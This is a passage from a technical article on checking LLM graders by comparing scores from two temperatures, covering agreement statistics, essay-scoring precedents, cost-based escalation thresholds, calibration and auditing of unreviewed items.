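$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that get score $i$ from the first rater and $j$ from the second, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With the common quadratic weights, $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

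Krippendorff's alpha has the same structure, $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, estimated from the pooled scores of all raters. It also works with more than two raters and with missing scores, and its distance measure can be chosen to suit scores that are categories, ranks or points.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Yagubyan used for one grader's repeated scores, can also cover several raters:

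$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{\sigma^2_{item} + \sigma^2_{rater} + \sigma^2_{residual}}$$

This version measures absolute agreement, so it falls if one rater is more lenient than another. A second version measures consistency and leaves out the rater term, so differences in leniency don't affect it.

The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. In the table, a grader first scores five essays 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. In one case, its second score for each essay is a point higher. In the other, four scores stay the same and the last one drops from 8 to 5.

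| | Every score one point higher | One score three points lower |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0.75 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (points) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ICC (absolute agreement) | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary correlation | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Essays with a gap of at least 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first two statistics favour the second case, and the next four favour the first. If a grader gives numerical scores, a team should report one of the statistics that account for the distance between scores.

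### Do two temperatures count as two raters?

If two examiners both give an essay a 7, we have more reason to trust the score than if only one had read it. The argument for trusting agreement between two temperatures in the same way starts from the fact that the LLM produces the two scores separately. The second score comes from a new request, so the LLM can't copy the first.

The argument also holds only if the two readings make largely separate errors. They do not, because both come from the same model and prompt, so only their sampling noise is separate.

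A higher temperature changes which explanations and scores come up, but only by reweighting possibilities to which the model already gave some probability. It adds no knowledge and no second interpretation of the rubric. Agreement between scores at the two temperatures is therefore intra-rater agreement, the same kind that Yagubyan measured with repeated runs at one temperature, rather than agreement between different raters.

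We can see how much this matters by using the earlier split of a score into true quality, offset, grader-by-item error and noise. If $V_Q$, $V_b$, $V_e$ and $V_\varepsilon$ are the variances of these parts, and the parts are independent, then

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{intra} = \frac{V_Q + V_e}{V_Q + V_e + V_\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{inter} = \frac{V_Q}{V_Q + V_b + V_e + V_\varepsilon}$$

The grader-by-item error is in the numerator of the first formula because the grader repeats it, which makes it look like a real difference between items. With variances of 4 for quality, 0.5 for offsets, 1.5 for grader-by-item error and 0.25 for noise, intra-rater agreement is 0.96 and inter-rater agreement is 0.64. If the grader-by-item variance doubles to 3, the graders become less accurate and inter-rater agreement falls to 0.52, but intra-rater agreement rises to 0.97.

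Human raters don't make fully independent errors either, because they work from the same rubric and often have similar backgrounds. In a 2013 account of essay scoring, ETS, which runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, says that it must teach raters the rubric, certify them, monitor their work and retrain them if necessary. Such training reduces differences between raters, but it can also teach them all the same mistake. If a third of the grader-by-item variance in the example came from an error that all raters share, inter-rater agreement would rise from 0.64 to 0.72 without anyone becoming more accurate. Agreement between humans is imperfect evidence that a score is right, but it is better than agreement between two readings by one model.

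In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers' grades for German law exam solutions varied roughly four times as much as repeated grades from GPT-5.4-mini. At $T = 1$, the model's repeated scores for each solution written by a language model had a standard deviation of 3.45 points on a 100-point scale. Three human reviewers who graded the same solution without seeing each other's marks were 23.9 points apart on average, from lowest to highest. A range and a standard deviation aren't directly comparable, but for three normally distributed grades, a range of 23.9 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14.

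That doesn't make the grader four times as accurate. Its standard deviation implies that two runs typically differ by about 4 points, but it was 13.1 points away from the reviewers' average on the 15 solutions by language models that humans also graded. Some of that distance comes from the reviewers' noise, but comparing two runs would reveal little of the rest.

### Describing a dataset and sorting single items

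A gap threshold is used to decide what happens to each item, which kappa can't do because it describes a whole set of scores. In the earlier example, a kappa of 0.72 doesn't show which 50 of the 1,000 answers have conflicting verdicts. The two-temperature check would send those 50 to humans.

Nor does kappa predict how much human work the check will create. In each row below, the two readings agree on 95% of 1,000 items:

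| Share that each reading passes | Chance agreement | Kappa | Items sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 50 |
| 97% | 0.94 | 0.14 | 50 |

On a widely used scale that Han and colleagues also adopt, these kappas count as "almost perfect", "substantial" and "slight". The workload is the same in all three cases, but the verdicts differ in how informative they are about individual items. In the last row, each reading fails 30 items but only 5 items fail in both, so a single failing verdict there means very little.

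A grader that gives every essay a 7 has perfect percent agreement and no gaps, but its kappa is undefined because the numerator and denominator are both zero. The check would pass every essay, although the scores contain no information about quality. This is a good reason to calculate an agreement statistic and look at the spread of scores on a pilot sample, even if the gap threshold alone later determines which items humans review.

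Reports should describe agreement between two temperatures as a measure of repeatability. If a team calls it inter-rater agreement, readers will reasonably assume that a second rater scored the items.

### What essay marking does with a large gap

The closest human precedent for the two-temperature check is adding another reader when two essay scores are far apart. *E-rater as a Quality Control on Human Scores* (Monaghan and Bridgeman, 2005) describes the rule that ETS then used for GRE essays. Two trained readers scored each essay from 1 to 6. If their scores differed by more than one point, a third reader resolved the discrepancy. Otherwise, the essay got the average of the two scores.

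With whole-number scores, this means that a gap of 2 points brought in the third reader. Two points are 40% of the range from 1 to 6, but 40% of the range from 1 to 10 is 3.6 points, so a team can't copy the threshold from one scale to another.

Monaghan and Bridgeman describe a system that is cheaper than using two human readers. One human reads each essay, and a program called e-rater checks the score. If the two scores are close, the human score stands. Otherwise, a second human reads the essay, which happened about 15% of the time. They don't report how often a third reading was needed when two humans scored each essay.

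To test the system, ETS used 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. The final score from one sitting, based on at least four human ratings, served as the standard for the other:

| How ETS scored each essay | Within half a point of the other sitting | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One human | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One human, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
| Two humans | 76.6% | 94.0% |
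| Average of one human and e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Giving every essay a second human reader raised the half-point figure by 3.7 percentage points. The e-rater check raised it by 2.6 points with 15% of the extra readings. If ETS had given second readings to a random 15% of essays, we would expect a gain of about 0.6 points. This is good evidence that a large gap between two scores can identify essays that need another reader.

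However, this evidence is about two very different readers. E-rater measures about ten features of an essay, such as grammatical errors, range of vocabulary and organisation, and ETS set it up using thousands of essays that humans had scored. It isn't a language model of the kind people now use as graders. A tired human and e-rater make mistakes for different reasons, so their scores often differ when one of them is wrong. Two readings by the same language model don't have this advantage. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since an average of two different kinds of reader did slightly better than two humans.

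ETS also tested the effect of bias in the checking program. In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) introduced a bias, as if the developers had trained e-rater on weaker test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than before. This is probably because the biased program disagreed with the first reader more often, so more essays got a second human score. Bias in that system costs money but does little harm to the scores, because e-rater's score never counts towards the result. A two-temperature check lacks this protection because the LLM's score can count.

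The 2005 rule may have changed since. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* confirms that essays still receive an e-rater score, but doesn't say how large a discrepancy triggers another reading. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide from a test-preparation company, says that ETS averages the human and e-rater scores if they "closely agree". Otherwise, a second human reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. If so, e-rater's errors would affect some final scores, but a test-preparation guide is weaker evidence than ETS's own account.

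Texas uses a system closer to LLM grading, in which a program scores the written answers in state school tests and humans rescore some of them. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* discusses how to ensure that 25% of answers go to humans. Some go because the program has low confidence in its score, some because it has flagged them as unusual, and some at random. If too few answers qualify, the agency can raise the confidence threshold or enlarge the random sample. Raising the threshold adds more answers with low-confidence scores. Only enlarging the random sample would help to find the high-confidence errors that a two-temperature check also misses, because it adds mostly answers with high-confidence scores.

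### Items with more than one defensible score

Discrepancy rules in essay marking assume that another reading will bring the score closer to the right one, but some items may have no single right score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating task indeterminate when an item can have several correct ratings, either because the item or the criterion is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture in which someone posts it.

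They trace variation in human ratings to three sources. Raters interpret the task differently, they make careless mistakes, and they often have to choose one option when they consider several reasonable. For item $i$, the distribution of the answers that raters actually give is

$$O_i = F_i(E_i\theta_i^*)$$

The term $\theta_i^*$ describes which sets of answers raters would accept after careful thought. The matrix $E_i$ accounts for their mistakes, and $F_i$ describes how they choose one answer from the set they accept.

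The last step can change the result by itself. Suppose 30% of raters accept only "toxic" as a label for a comment, 20% accept only "not toxic", and 50% accept either. If the raters who accept either label choose "toxic" 80% of the time, perhaps because the instructions stress caution, 70% of all ratings will be "toxic". If they choose it 20% of the time, only 40% will be. The majority label changes from "toxic" to "not toxic", even though each rater still accepts the same labels.

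A grader that always outputs "not toxic" would look wrong under the first set of instructions and right under the second. This can affect which grader a team selects. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on toxicity ratings, and the grader selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers.

The two-temperature check would be useful here if a grader's scores varied most on items that human annotators disagree about. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing the spread of a grader's probabilities with the spread of human judgments on the same items. On 961 comparisons from MT-Bench, the rank correlation between the two spreads was 0.19 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, depending on the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.14 to 0.24 when the model gave scores and about zero when it only named the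 better answer.

They repeated the analysis with 1,000 chatbot responses that several people had rated on five qualities:

| Quality | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Coherence | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Complexity | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Verbosity | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose a team flags the tenth of items on which the grader's scores vary most. If the spread in the grader's scores and the spread in human scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.24, this would catch only about 19% of the tenth of items on which people disagree most. Flagging items at random would catch 10%.

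The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because the MT-Bench items had only about 2.6 human judgments each. A standard deviation estimated from two or three judgments is noisy, and the noise lowers the measured correlation. However, Wang and colleagues used the grader's whole probability distribution. A single difference between scores at two temperatures contains less information, so it would probably predict human disagreement less well.

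Competent people will still disagree on some flagged items, and the reviewer needs a way to record this. A sensible procedure is for the reviewer to read the item before looking at the grader's scores and write down every score they could defend. If the grader gave 7 and 3, and the reviewer could defend only a 3 or a 4, the 7 is an error and the reviewer should correct it. If the reviewer could defend both 7 and 3, the gap reveals an ambiguity.

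The next step depends on where the ambiguity comes from. If the rubric doesn't say whether to deduct marks once or for every unsupported claim, someone should settle the rule and regrade all the essays it affects, because changing one student's mark would leave others with the same problem. If the rubric is clear but reasonable graders could still disagree, the team needs a rule set in advance, such as averaging two separate human marks. The midpoint of the LLM grader's scores is a poor substitute, since an essay that deserves either a 7 or a 3 may not deserve a 5 under any reading of the rubric.

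A benchmark or safety test doesn't always need one verdict per item. If reviewers consider 60 of 1,000 replies clearly unsafe and another 40 open to dispute, the team can report an unsafe rate of 6% to 10%. Forcing a verdict on each of the 40 would give a more precise figure, but where it fell in that range would depend on how reviewers happened to resolve their doubts.

### Testing whether a grader can stand in for a human

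Before using either reading, a team needs to know whether the grader's scores are good enough, and teams commonly check this by comparing them with human scores. Han and colleagues did this for 54 models. Each model judged 1,994 answers against reference answers, and three trained annotators scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. They averaged each model's scores over two prompts, which removes the difference between scores that a disagreement check would use.

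They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 models passed. A grader that always scores 0.3 points too low can still correlate perfectly with the human scores, so they also calculated each model's average kappa with the annotators and compared it with the annotators' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. Of the 36 models, 27 passed this second test, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.813. GPT-4o passed the first test with a correlation of 0.818 but failed the second with a kappa of 0.728.

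A model passed the second test if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. This cutoff is imprecise because three annotators form only three pairs, which is very little data for estimating a standard deviation. The published results also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801, since Llama 3.1 70B counts as above average with a kappa of 0.798. The other models' scores suggest that the comparison used a human average of about 0.78.

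Four models agreed with the annotators clearly more than the annotators agreed with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that these models may be more reliable than individual people, or may ignore subtleties that cause reasonable disagreement. A simpler possible explanation is that comparing two people's scores includes noise from both, while comparing a model's scores with a person's includes human noise from only one. A steady grader of average accuracy can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other.

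Nagl and colleagues used a stricter test, the alternative annotator test (alt-test), which measures whether a grader could replace a particular reviewer. The test leaves out one reviewer and, for each solution, compares how far that reviewer and the grader each are from the other reviewers' grades. The grader wins against the left-out reviewer if the data show that the reviewer's advantage is smaller than a fixed allowance, here 15 percentage points. The test repeats this for every reviewer, and the grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

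Five reviewers graded 45 exam solutions, with three reviewers per solution. On the 30 solutions people wrote, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won against two, and the other two graders each won against at most one.

These results are fragile. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the solutions in a comparison, while the test's developers recommend 50 to 100. When Nagl and colleagues left out two solutions that Opus 4.7 had failed to score, GPT-5.4-mini's wins rose from three to four. No grader's confidence interval lay entirely above the pass mark. Nagl and colleagues describe the two passes as a promising direction rather than an established result.

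On the 15 solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini did not win against any of the reviewers, and Nagl and colleagues report the same kind of drop for all six graders. Its correlation with the average human grade was also lower, at 0.64 compared with 0.76 for the human-written solutions. The sample is small, but it suggests that a grader validated on human writing may do worse on text from other models, which matters to anyone grading benchmark answers or chatbot replies.

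Whether a grader passes the alt-test also depends on how much the reviewers disagree. If their grades are noisy, a grader can pass without being very accurate. The law reviewers' grades were noisy, with an ICC of 0.63 for a single reviewer's grade, compared with 0.84 for the average of three. On a task like this, one reviewer's grade for a flagged solution may also be unreliable, so the most consequential cases need two or three separate human grades.

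## Choosing the threshold and using the human reviews

Every human review costs money, so a team has to decide which gaps are worth a reviewer's time. A review pays for itself when

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{gap}) \times C_{error} > C_{review}$$

The first term is the probability that the score the team would otherwise keep is wrong, given the gap between the two readings. If a review costs \$5 and an uncorrected error costs \$50, the team should review items whose probability of error is above 10%. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) uses \$5 as an example price for one human judgment and puts an LLM judgment at \$0.01 or less. At those prices, a second reading of 10,000 items costs at most \$100, and having humans score them all costs \$50,000.

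The cost of an error is harder to estimate than the cost of a review, and it can depend on the direction of the error. If a review costs \$5, passing a dangerous chatbot reply costs \$1,000, and failing a harmless one costs \$50, then a "pass" is worth reviewing when its probability of error is above 0.5%, and a "fail" when it is above 10%.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. Suppose they correct a wrong score with probability $r$ and spoil a correct one with probability $s$. A review is then worthwhile when

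$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{gap}) > \frac{C_{review}/C_{error} + s}{r + s}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.02$, the break-even point rises from 10% to 13%.

### Are unstable scores more often wrong?

A threshold would be pointless if the error rate were the same at every gap. If 8% of scores were wrong at every gap, no item would be worth a \$5 review, and if 12% were wrong, every item would be.

Lail and Markham tested whether variation between runs predicts errors. Their graders scored each of four answers to a question eight times at $T = 1$, and a judgment counted as correct only if the right answer had the highest average score. The standard deviation of the eight scores predicted incorrect judgments with an AUC of about 0.60. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect judgment has a larger standard deviation than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

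With an AUC of 0.60, reviewing the 10% of items with the largest spread would catch about 16% of the errors, compared with 10% for a random tenth. This assumes that 21% of judgments are wrong and that the spreads for correct and incorrect judgments follow normal distributions of equal width. The two-temperature check would probably do worse because it has only two scores per item.

Lail and Markham used the spread to decide which answers a larger model should score again, and they advise against it. One version of this routing reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of their baseline, while averaging eight scores from the smaller model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. This is weaker evidence against human review, because the larger model was only slightly more accurate than the smaller one (81.5% against 79.2% with eight scores each) and rescoring one of four answers rarely changed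 which ranked first. Neither problem applies when a human corrects a single essay's score.

Adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.64, although the average spread hardly changed. Clearer instructions may therefore make the spread a better sign of error.

*Grade Guard* (Dadu, Singh and Banerjee, 2025) tested a system much closer to the two-temperature check. Its graders marked short answers from an introductory computer science course on a scale from 0 to 5. Each grader marked every answer ten times at one temperature. If the standard deviation of those marks exceeded a threshold, the system sent the answer to a human. Otherwise, it kept the average mark. The table is calculated from the paper's counts for 2,420 answers and assumes that the counts with and without the system describe the same marks. A large error is a mark more than one point away from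 the human mark.

| Grader | Temperature | Threshold (standard deviation in points) | Answers sent to humans | Large errors among all answers | Large errors among answers sent | Share of large errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Pro | 0.1 | 0.3 | 335 | 20% | 49% | 34% |
| Solar Mini | 1.1 | 0.4 | 979 | 25% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2 | 0.8 | 21 | 33% | 71% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4 | 31% | 50% | 0.3% |

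For all four graders, large errors were more common among the answers sent to humans than among the answers overall, though only four of the answers graded by Gemini were sent, which is too few to show much. With Solar Pro, the system caught 164 large errors in 335 reviews, while 335 randomly chosen answers would have included about 66. With GPT-4o mini, it caught 15 and missed 788, because the threshold was so high that the system sent almost no answers to humans, even though a third of the marks had large errors.

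*Trust or Escalate* (2025) studies when to trust a grader's choice between two texts. It tested a measure of how much the meaning of sampled explanations varies, which worked about as well as simpler measures, such as the probability the grader assigns to its verdict. For GPT-4-turbo, that probability predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUC of 0.64 on chatbot answers and 0.73 on summaries. The evidence so far suggests that unstable scores are more often wrong, but that checking for instability finds only a minority of the errors unless humans review a large share of the items.

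### A worked example with 1,000 items

As an invented example, suppose a grader scores 1,000 items and gets 100 wrong. Forty of the errors are unstable, meaning the grader sometimes gives a very different score, and the check flags them half the time. The other 60 are stable, and the check flags only 2% of them. It also flags 5% of the correct scores, because some of those are noisy too.

| Type of item | Number | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
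|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable error | 40 | 50% | 20.0 |
| Stable error | 60 | 2% | 1.2 |
| Correct score | 900 | 5% | 45.0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 66.2 |

Humans review about 66 items and find about 21 of the 100 errors. With 66 items chosen at random, they would find about 7. If the reviewers are always right, the error rate across all items falls from 10% to about 7.9%.

At \$5 each, the reviews cost \$330 and prevent about \$1,050 in losses, assuming each error costs \$50. About 32% of the flagged scores are wrong, well above the 10% break-even point. Among the roughly 934 unflagged items, 8.4% are wrong, so reviewing them would cost more than it saved. But if an error cost \$60, the break-even point would fall to 8.3%, and the team should review everything. The error rate among unflagged items is nearly as high as in the whole batch, so a small increase in the cost of an error can make the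 check pointless.

The result also depends on how many of the errors are unstable. If only 6 of the 100 errors were unstable, the check would flag about 50 items and catch 5 errors, and the reviews would fall just short of being worthwhile. In the original example, the flag has an AUC of 0.58, slightly below the 0.60 that Lail and Markham measured with eight readings, so the example isn't unusually pessimistic.

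### Calibrating the threshold on human scores

A team can't know in advance how many of its grader's errors are unstable, so it has to measure how often scores are wrong at each gap. One way to do this is as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the items the grader will really handle, including items with no gap.
2. Have people score the sample without seeing the grader's scores.
3. Decide what counts as an error, such as a difference of at least two points or a changed pass/fail result.
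4. Run both readings on every item, and count the errors at each gap.
5. Choose the threshold with the lowest total cost, then test it once on a second sample that played no part in the choice.

Here are invented results for a sample of 500 items with 50 errors:

| Gap | Items | Errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 2 | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| 1 | 150 | 12 | 8% |
| 0 | 300 | 21 | 7% |

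Adding up the rows from the top gives the share of errors caught at each escalation rate, which a team can plot as a curve. With the same costs of \$5 and \$50, it also gives the total cost of each threshold:

| Send to a human | Escalation rate | Errors caught | Cost of reviews | Cost of remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | \$0 | \$2,500 | \$2,500 |
| Gaps of 3 or more | 3% | 16% | \$75 | \$2,100 | \$2,175 |
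| Gaps of 2 or more | 10% | 34% | \$250 | \$1,650 | \$1,900 |
| Gaps of 1 or more | 40% | 58% | \$1,000 | \$1,050 | \$2,050 |
| Everything | 100% | 100% | \$2,500 | \$0 | \$2,500 |

A threshold of 2 is cheapest. Lowering it to 1 would catch another 12 errors but require 150 more reviews, so only 8% of the extra items are wrong. The error rate for all items with a gap of at least 1 is 14.5%, but this doesn't justify the lower threshold because it includes items with larger gaps, which the team would review anyway.

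Even 500 human scores leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the share of errors at a gap of 1 runs from about 4% to 14%, so a threshold of 1 could still be the better choice. At a gap of 2, the interval runs from about 12% to 43%, all above the break-even point.

The second sample is necessary because the threshold that does best in any one sample does so partly by luck. This effect is small with four possible thresholds, but it grows if the team also tries several high temperatures, prompts and definitions of an error, and keeps the best combination. Answers to the same exam question should all go into the same sample, because a grader that misunderstands the question is likely to make the same mistake on each of them.

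Dadu and colleagues chose the temperature and threshold using up to 435 answers, then tested the system on the full dataset, which included those answers. For each question, they picked one answer from each of five score ranges, so the tuning sample probably had a different mix of good and bad answers than the full dataset. Their rule for choosing the threshold gave equal weight to the grader's average error and the share of answers sent to humans. This sets an implicit tradeoff between grading errors and human reviews, which may be why the system sent so few of GPT-4o mini's answers to people.

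### What a gap of 2 means on different scales

A gap of 2 between the two scores is large on a scale from 0 to 5 but trivial on one from 0 to 100. Converting the threshold in proportion to the range isn't enough, because a grader may use two scales differently.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the same answers on 13 numerical scales, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. They converted all the scores to a 0–100 range and compared each scale with a 0–5 scale. On average, 14.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Switching from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 4.8% of scores by more than 10 points on a set of mathematics problems, but 20% on a test of following detailed instructions.

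Sampling noise probably accounts for part of this. For a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, one of the study's tables shows that 28.8% of scores moved on a set of chatbot questions, while another shows 13.8%. Unless the setup changed between the two, the difference suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

The most extreme result seems to come from graders' tendency to give round numbers. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points, but on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. A grader that gives an excellent answer a 7 instead of a 7.2 takes 20 points off the answer's converted score, which would explain most of the change.

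The same problem can arise on an ordinary scale when a grader favours certain numbers. If a grader on a scale from 1 to 10 uses almost only 3, 5, 7 and 9, a threshold of 2 flags nearly every change of score, including one between neighbouring levels such as 5 and 7. For a grader that uses all ten numbers, a gap of 2 skips a level. On a scale from 0 to 100, a grader that uses only multiples of 5 will produce the same flags with a threshold of 1 as with a threshold of 5. Before choosing a threshold, a team should therefore count how often its grader uses each score and how often each gap occurs.

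Whole-number gaps also limit the escalation rates a team can choose. For the essay with a standard deviation of 1.0 described earlier, a threshold of 1 flags 60% of runs and a threshold of 2 flags 13%. If reviewers have time for 30% of such essays, the team can send them every essay with a gap of at least 2 and a random 36% of those with a gap of 1. The random sample also lets the team estimate how often scores with a gap of 1 are wrong.

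Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested which scale makes models agree best with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with the models at $T = 1$. Over all the items, the average model score agreed most closely with the average human score on 0–5 and least closely on 0–10, although the best scale varied between benchmarks. This modestly favours 0–5, but the study averaged over six models and allowed fractional scores, so it doesn't show which scale gives the most useful gaps between one grader's scores at two temperatures. If the grader returns only whole numbers, the smallest nonzero gap on 0–5 is a fifth of the range.

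### How *Trust or Escalate* guarantees agreement with humans

A calibrated threshold gives an estimate of the error rate among the scores that humans don't review. A team may want a guarantee instead, for example that the grader agrees with people on at least 90% of the unreviewed items. *Trust or Escalate* shows how to get one for graders that choose the better of two texts.

The method needs a measure of the grader's confidence and a set of items with human verdicts, usually 500. It starts with a very strict threshold, which keeps only the verdicts in which the grader is most confident, and counts how often they differ from the human ones. It then calculates an upper confidence bound on the true rate of disagreement:

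$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts kept, $k$ is the number that differ from the human verdict, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the promise fails. The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which $k$ or fewer disagreements would still be reasonably likely. The method loosens the threshold step by step until the bound is no longer below the target, then uses the last threshold that passed. Because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can try many of them without increasing the chance that the promise fails.

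With $\delta = 0.1$ and a target of at most 10% disagreement, a threshold with 20 disagreements among 300 kept verdicts would pass, since the bound is about 9%. With 25 disagreements, the threshold fails because the bound is nearly 11%, even though the observed rate is 8.3%.

The study tested this on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, and repeated each test 1,000 times with different random splits of the data:

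| How the threshold was set | Share of items graded without a human | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo grades everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo keeps verdicts with a stated probability of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold with at most 10% observed disagreement | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Full method, with the confidence bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

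The method in the third row uses the same kind of human data as the full method but leaves out the safety margin, and it missed the target more than half the time. The full method's coverage was only about two percentage points lower, partly because it also used a better measure of confidence and three graders. It tried the small model Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo and finally GPT-4-turbo, and left an item ungraded only if no model's confidence was high enough.

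The method measures confidence by showing the grader a few examples of one annotator's past choices, asking for a verdict, and repeating this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is low if the verdicts of these simulated annotators disagree. The method changes the prompt between readings instead of the temperature. For GPT-4-turbo, the method raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.72 on chatbot answers and from 0.73 to 0.76 on summaries.

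The guarantee holds only if the human-scored items are a random sample from the same population as the new ones and disagreement generally rises as the threshold loosens. The study tested the first assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of models and grading answers from another. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but at a target of 85% agreement, it graded 55% of the items instead of 63%. Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only to average agreement across all the kept items. A grader could meet a 90% target while agreeing with people on 95% of essays by native speakers and only 70% of essays by other students.

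A team could use a small gap between the two scores as the measure of confidence. The guarantee would still hold, but a weak measure leaves more items for humans to review. In the 1,000-item example, 8.4% of the unflagged scores are wrong. With 500 calibration items, the upper bound on that error rate would be slightly above 10%, so the check would miss even a target of 90% agreement. *Trust or Escalate* covers only choices between two texts and leaves numerical scores to future research.

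The items the method left ungraded were also harder for people. Among three to five extra annotators, an average of 82% chose the majority answer on those items, compared with 90% on the items the method graded. This is another reason to have more than one person score the most important flagged items.

### Auditing the items that nobody reviews

The grader, the prompt or the texts can change after calibration. The flagged items alone won't reveal a rise in stable errors, so the team also needs to review a random sample of the unflagged items.

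If reviewers check 300 of these and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

Three errors in 300 would put the bound at about 2.6%. The figures hold only for a random sample. Checking the 300 shortest essays because they are quick to read would show little about long ones, and a grader that overrates long essays would pass the audit.

In the 1,000-item example, an audit of 300 unflagged items would find about 25 errors. Auditing even 30 would find at least one error 93% of the time, so a small first audit can cheaply detect a serious problem. Showing that errors are rare requires a larger audit. At \$5 per item, 300 reviews cost \$1,500, more than four times the cost of reviewing the flagged items. But a team that grades 50,000 similar items can spread that cost over all of them.

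An audit can also show that errors share a cause, as with the wrong answer key described earlier. If 15 of the 25 errors come from one misread criterion, the team can correct the prompt and regrade the batch.

### When there are too many disagreements to review

Two readings can disagree on more items than humans have time to read. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, used GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, both at temperature zero, to judge whether each answer met its formatting requirements. The two models disagreed on 18,492 of 150,000 judgments (12.3%), and the team reviewed only 6,654 of those disagreements.

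They divided the disagreements into groups, or strata, by the model that wrote the answer, the grader that passed it, the type of formatting, and whether the instruction required or banned that formatting. They reviewed some disagreements from every group and gave each one the verdict they found better supported. Each unreviewed disagreement got the average result of the reviewed ones in its group. If reviewers read 40 of the 100 disagreements in a group and passed 10, each of the remaining 60 would count as 0.25 of a pass.

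Reviewing every group matters because the graders' reliability differed between groups. The reviewers sided with GPT-5.4 Mini in 94% of cases overall, but in 99.9% of cases where Qwen3-235B wrote the answer and 83.5% where GPT-5.6 Sol did. Applying the overall figure to every model would have shifted the models' scores by different amounts.

This approach suits benchmark averages but not individual grades, because a student can't receive 0.25 of a pass. For grades, the team has to review every flagged item, raise the threshold or find more reviewers.

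Gao and colleagues kept all 131,508 verdicts on which the graders agreed, without checking any. If 1% of those were wrong, about 1,300 errors would remain. Only a random audit could show the real number. The reviewers compared the two graders' evidence before deciding. That saves time but could lead them to overlook a problem that neither grader mentioned.

### Why correcting only flagged items can bias an average

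Correcting individual scores can make their average less accurate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers deserve to pass. A grader wrongly passes 50 bad answers and wrongly fails 50 good ones, so it reports the correct pass rate of 70% because its errors cancel out. The wrong passes are stable errors and the wrong fails are unstable. With the same flagging rates as before, the check finds 25 of the wrong fails but only one of the wrong passes:

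| | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Total errors | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before human review | 50 | 50 | 100 | 70.0% |
| After human review | 49 | 25 | 74 | 72.4% |

The individual verdicts are better, but the pass rate is now 2.4 percentage points too high. If a team compared two chatbots this way, the one with more unstable fails would gain an unfair advantage.

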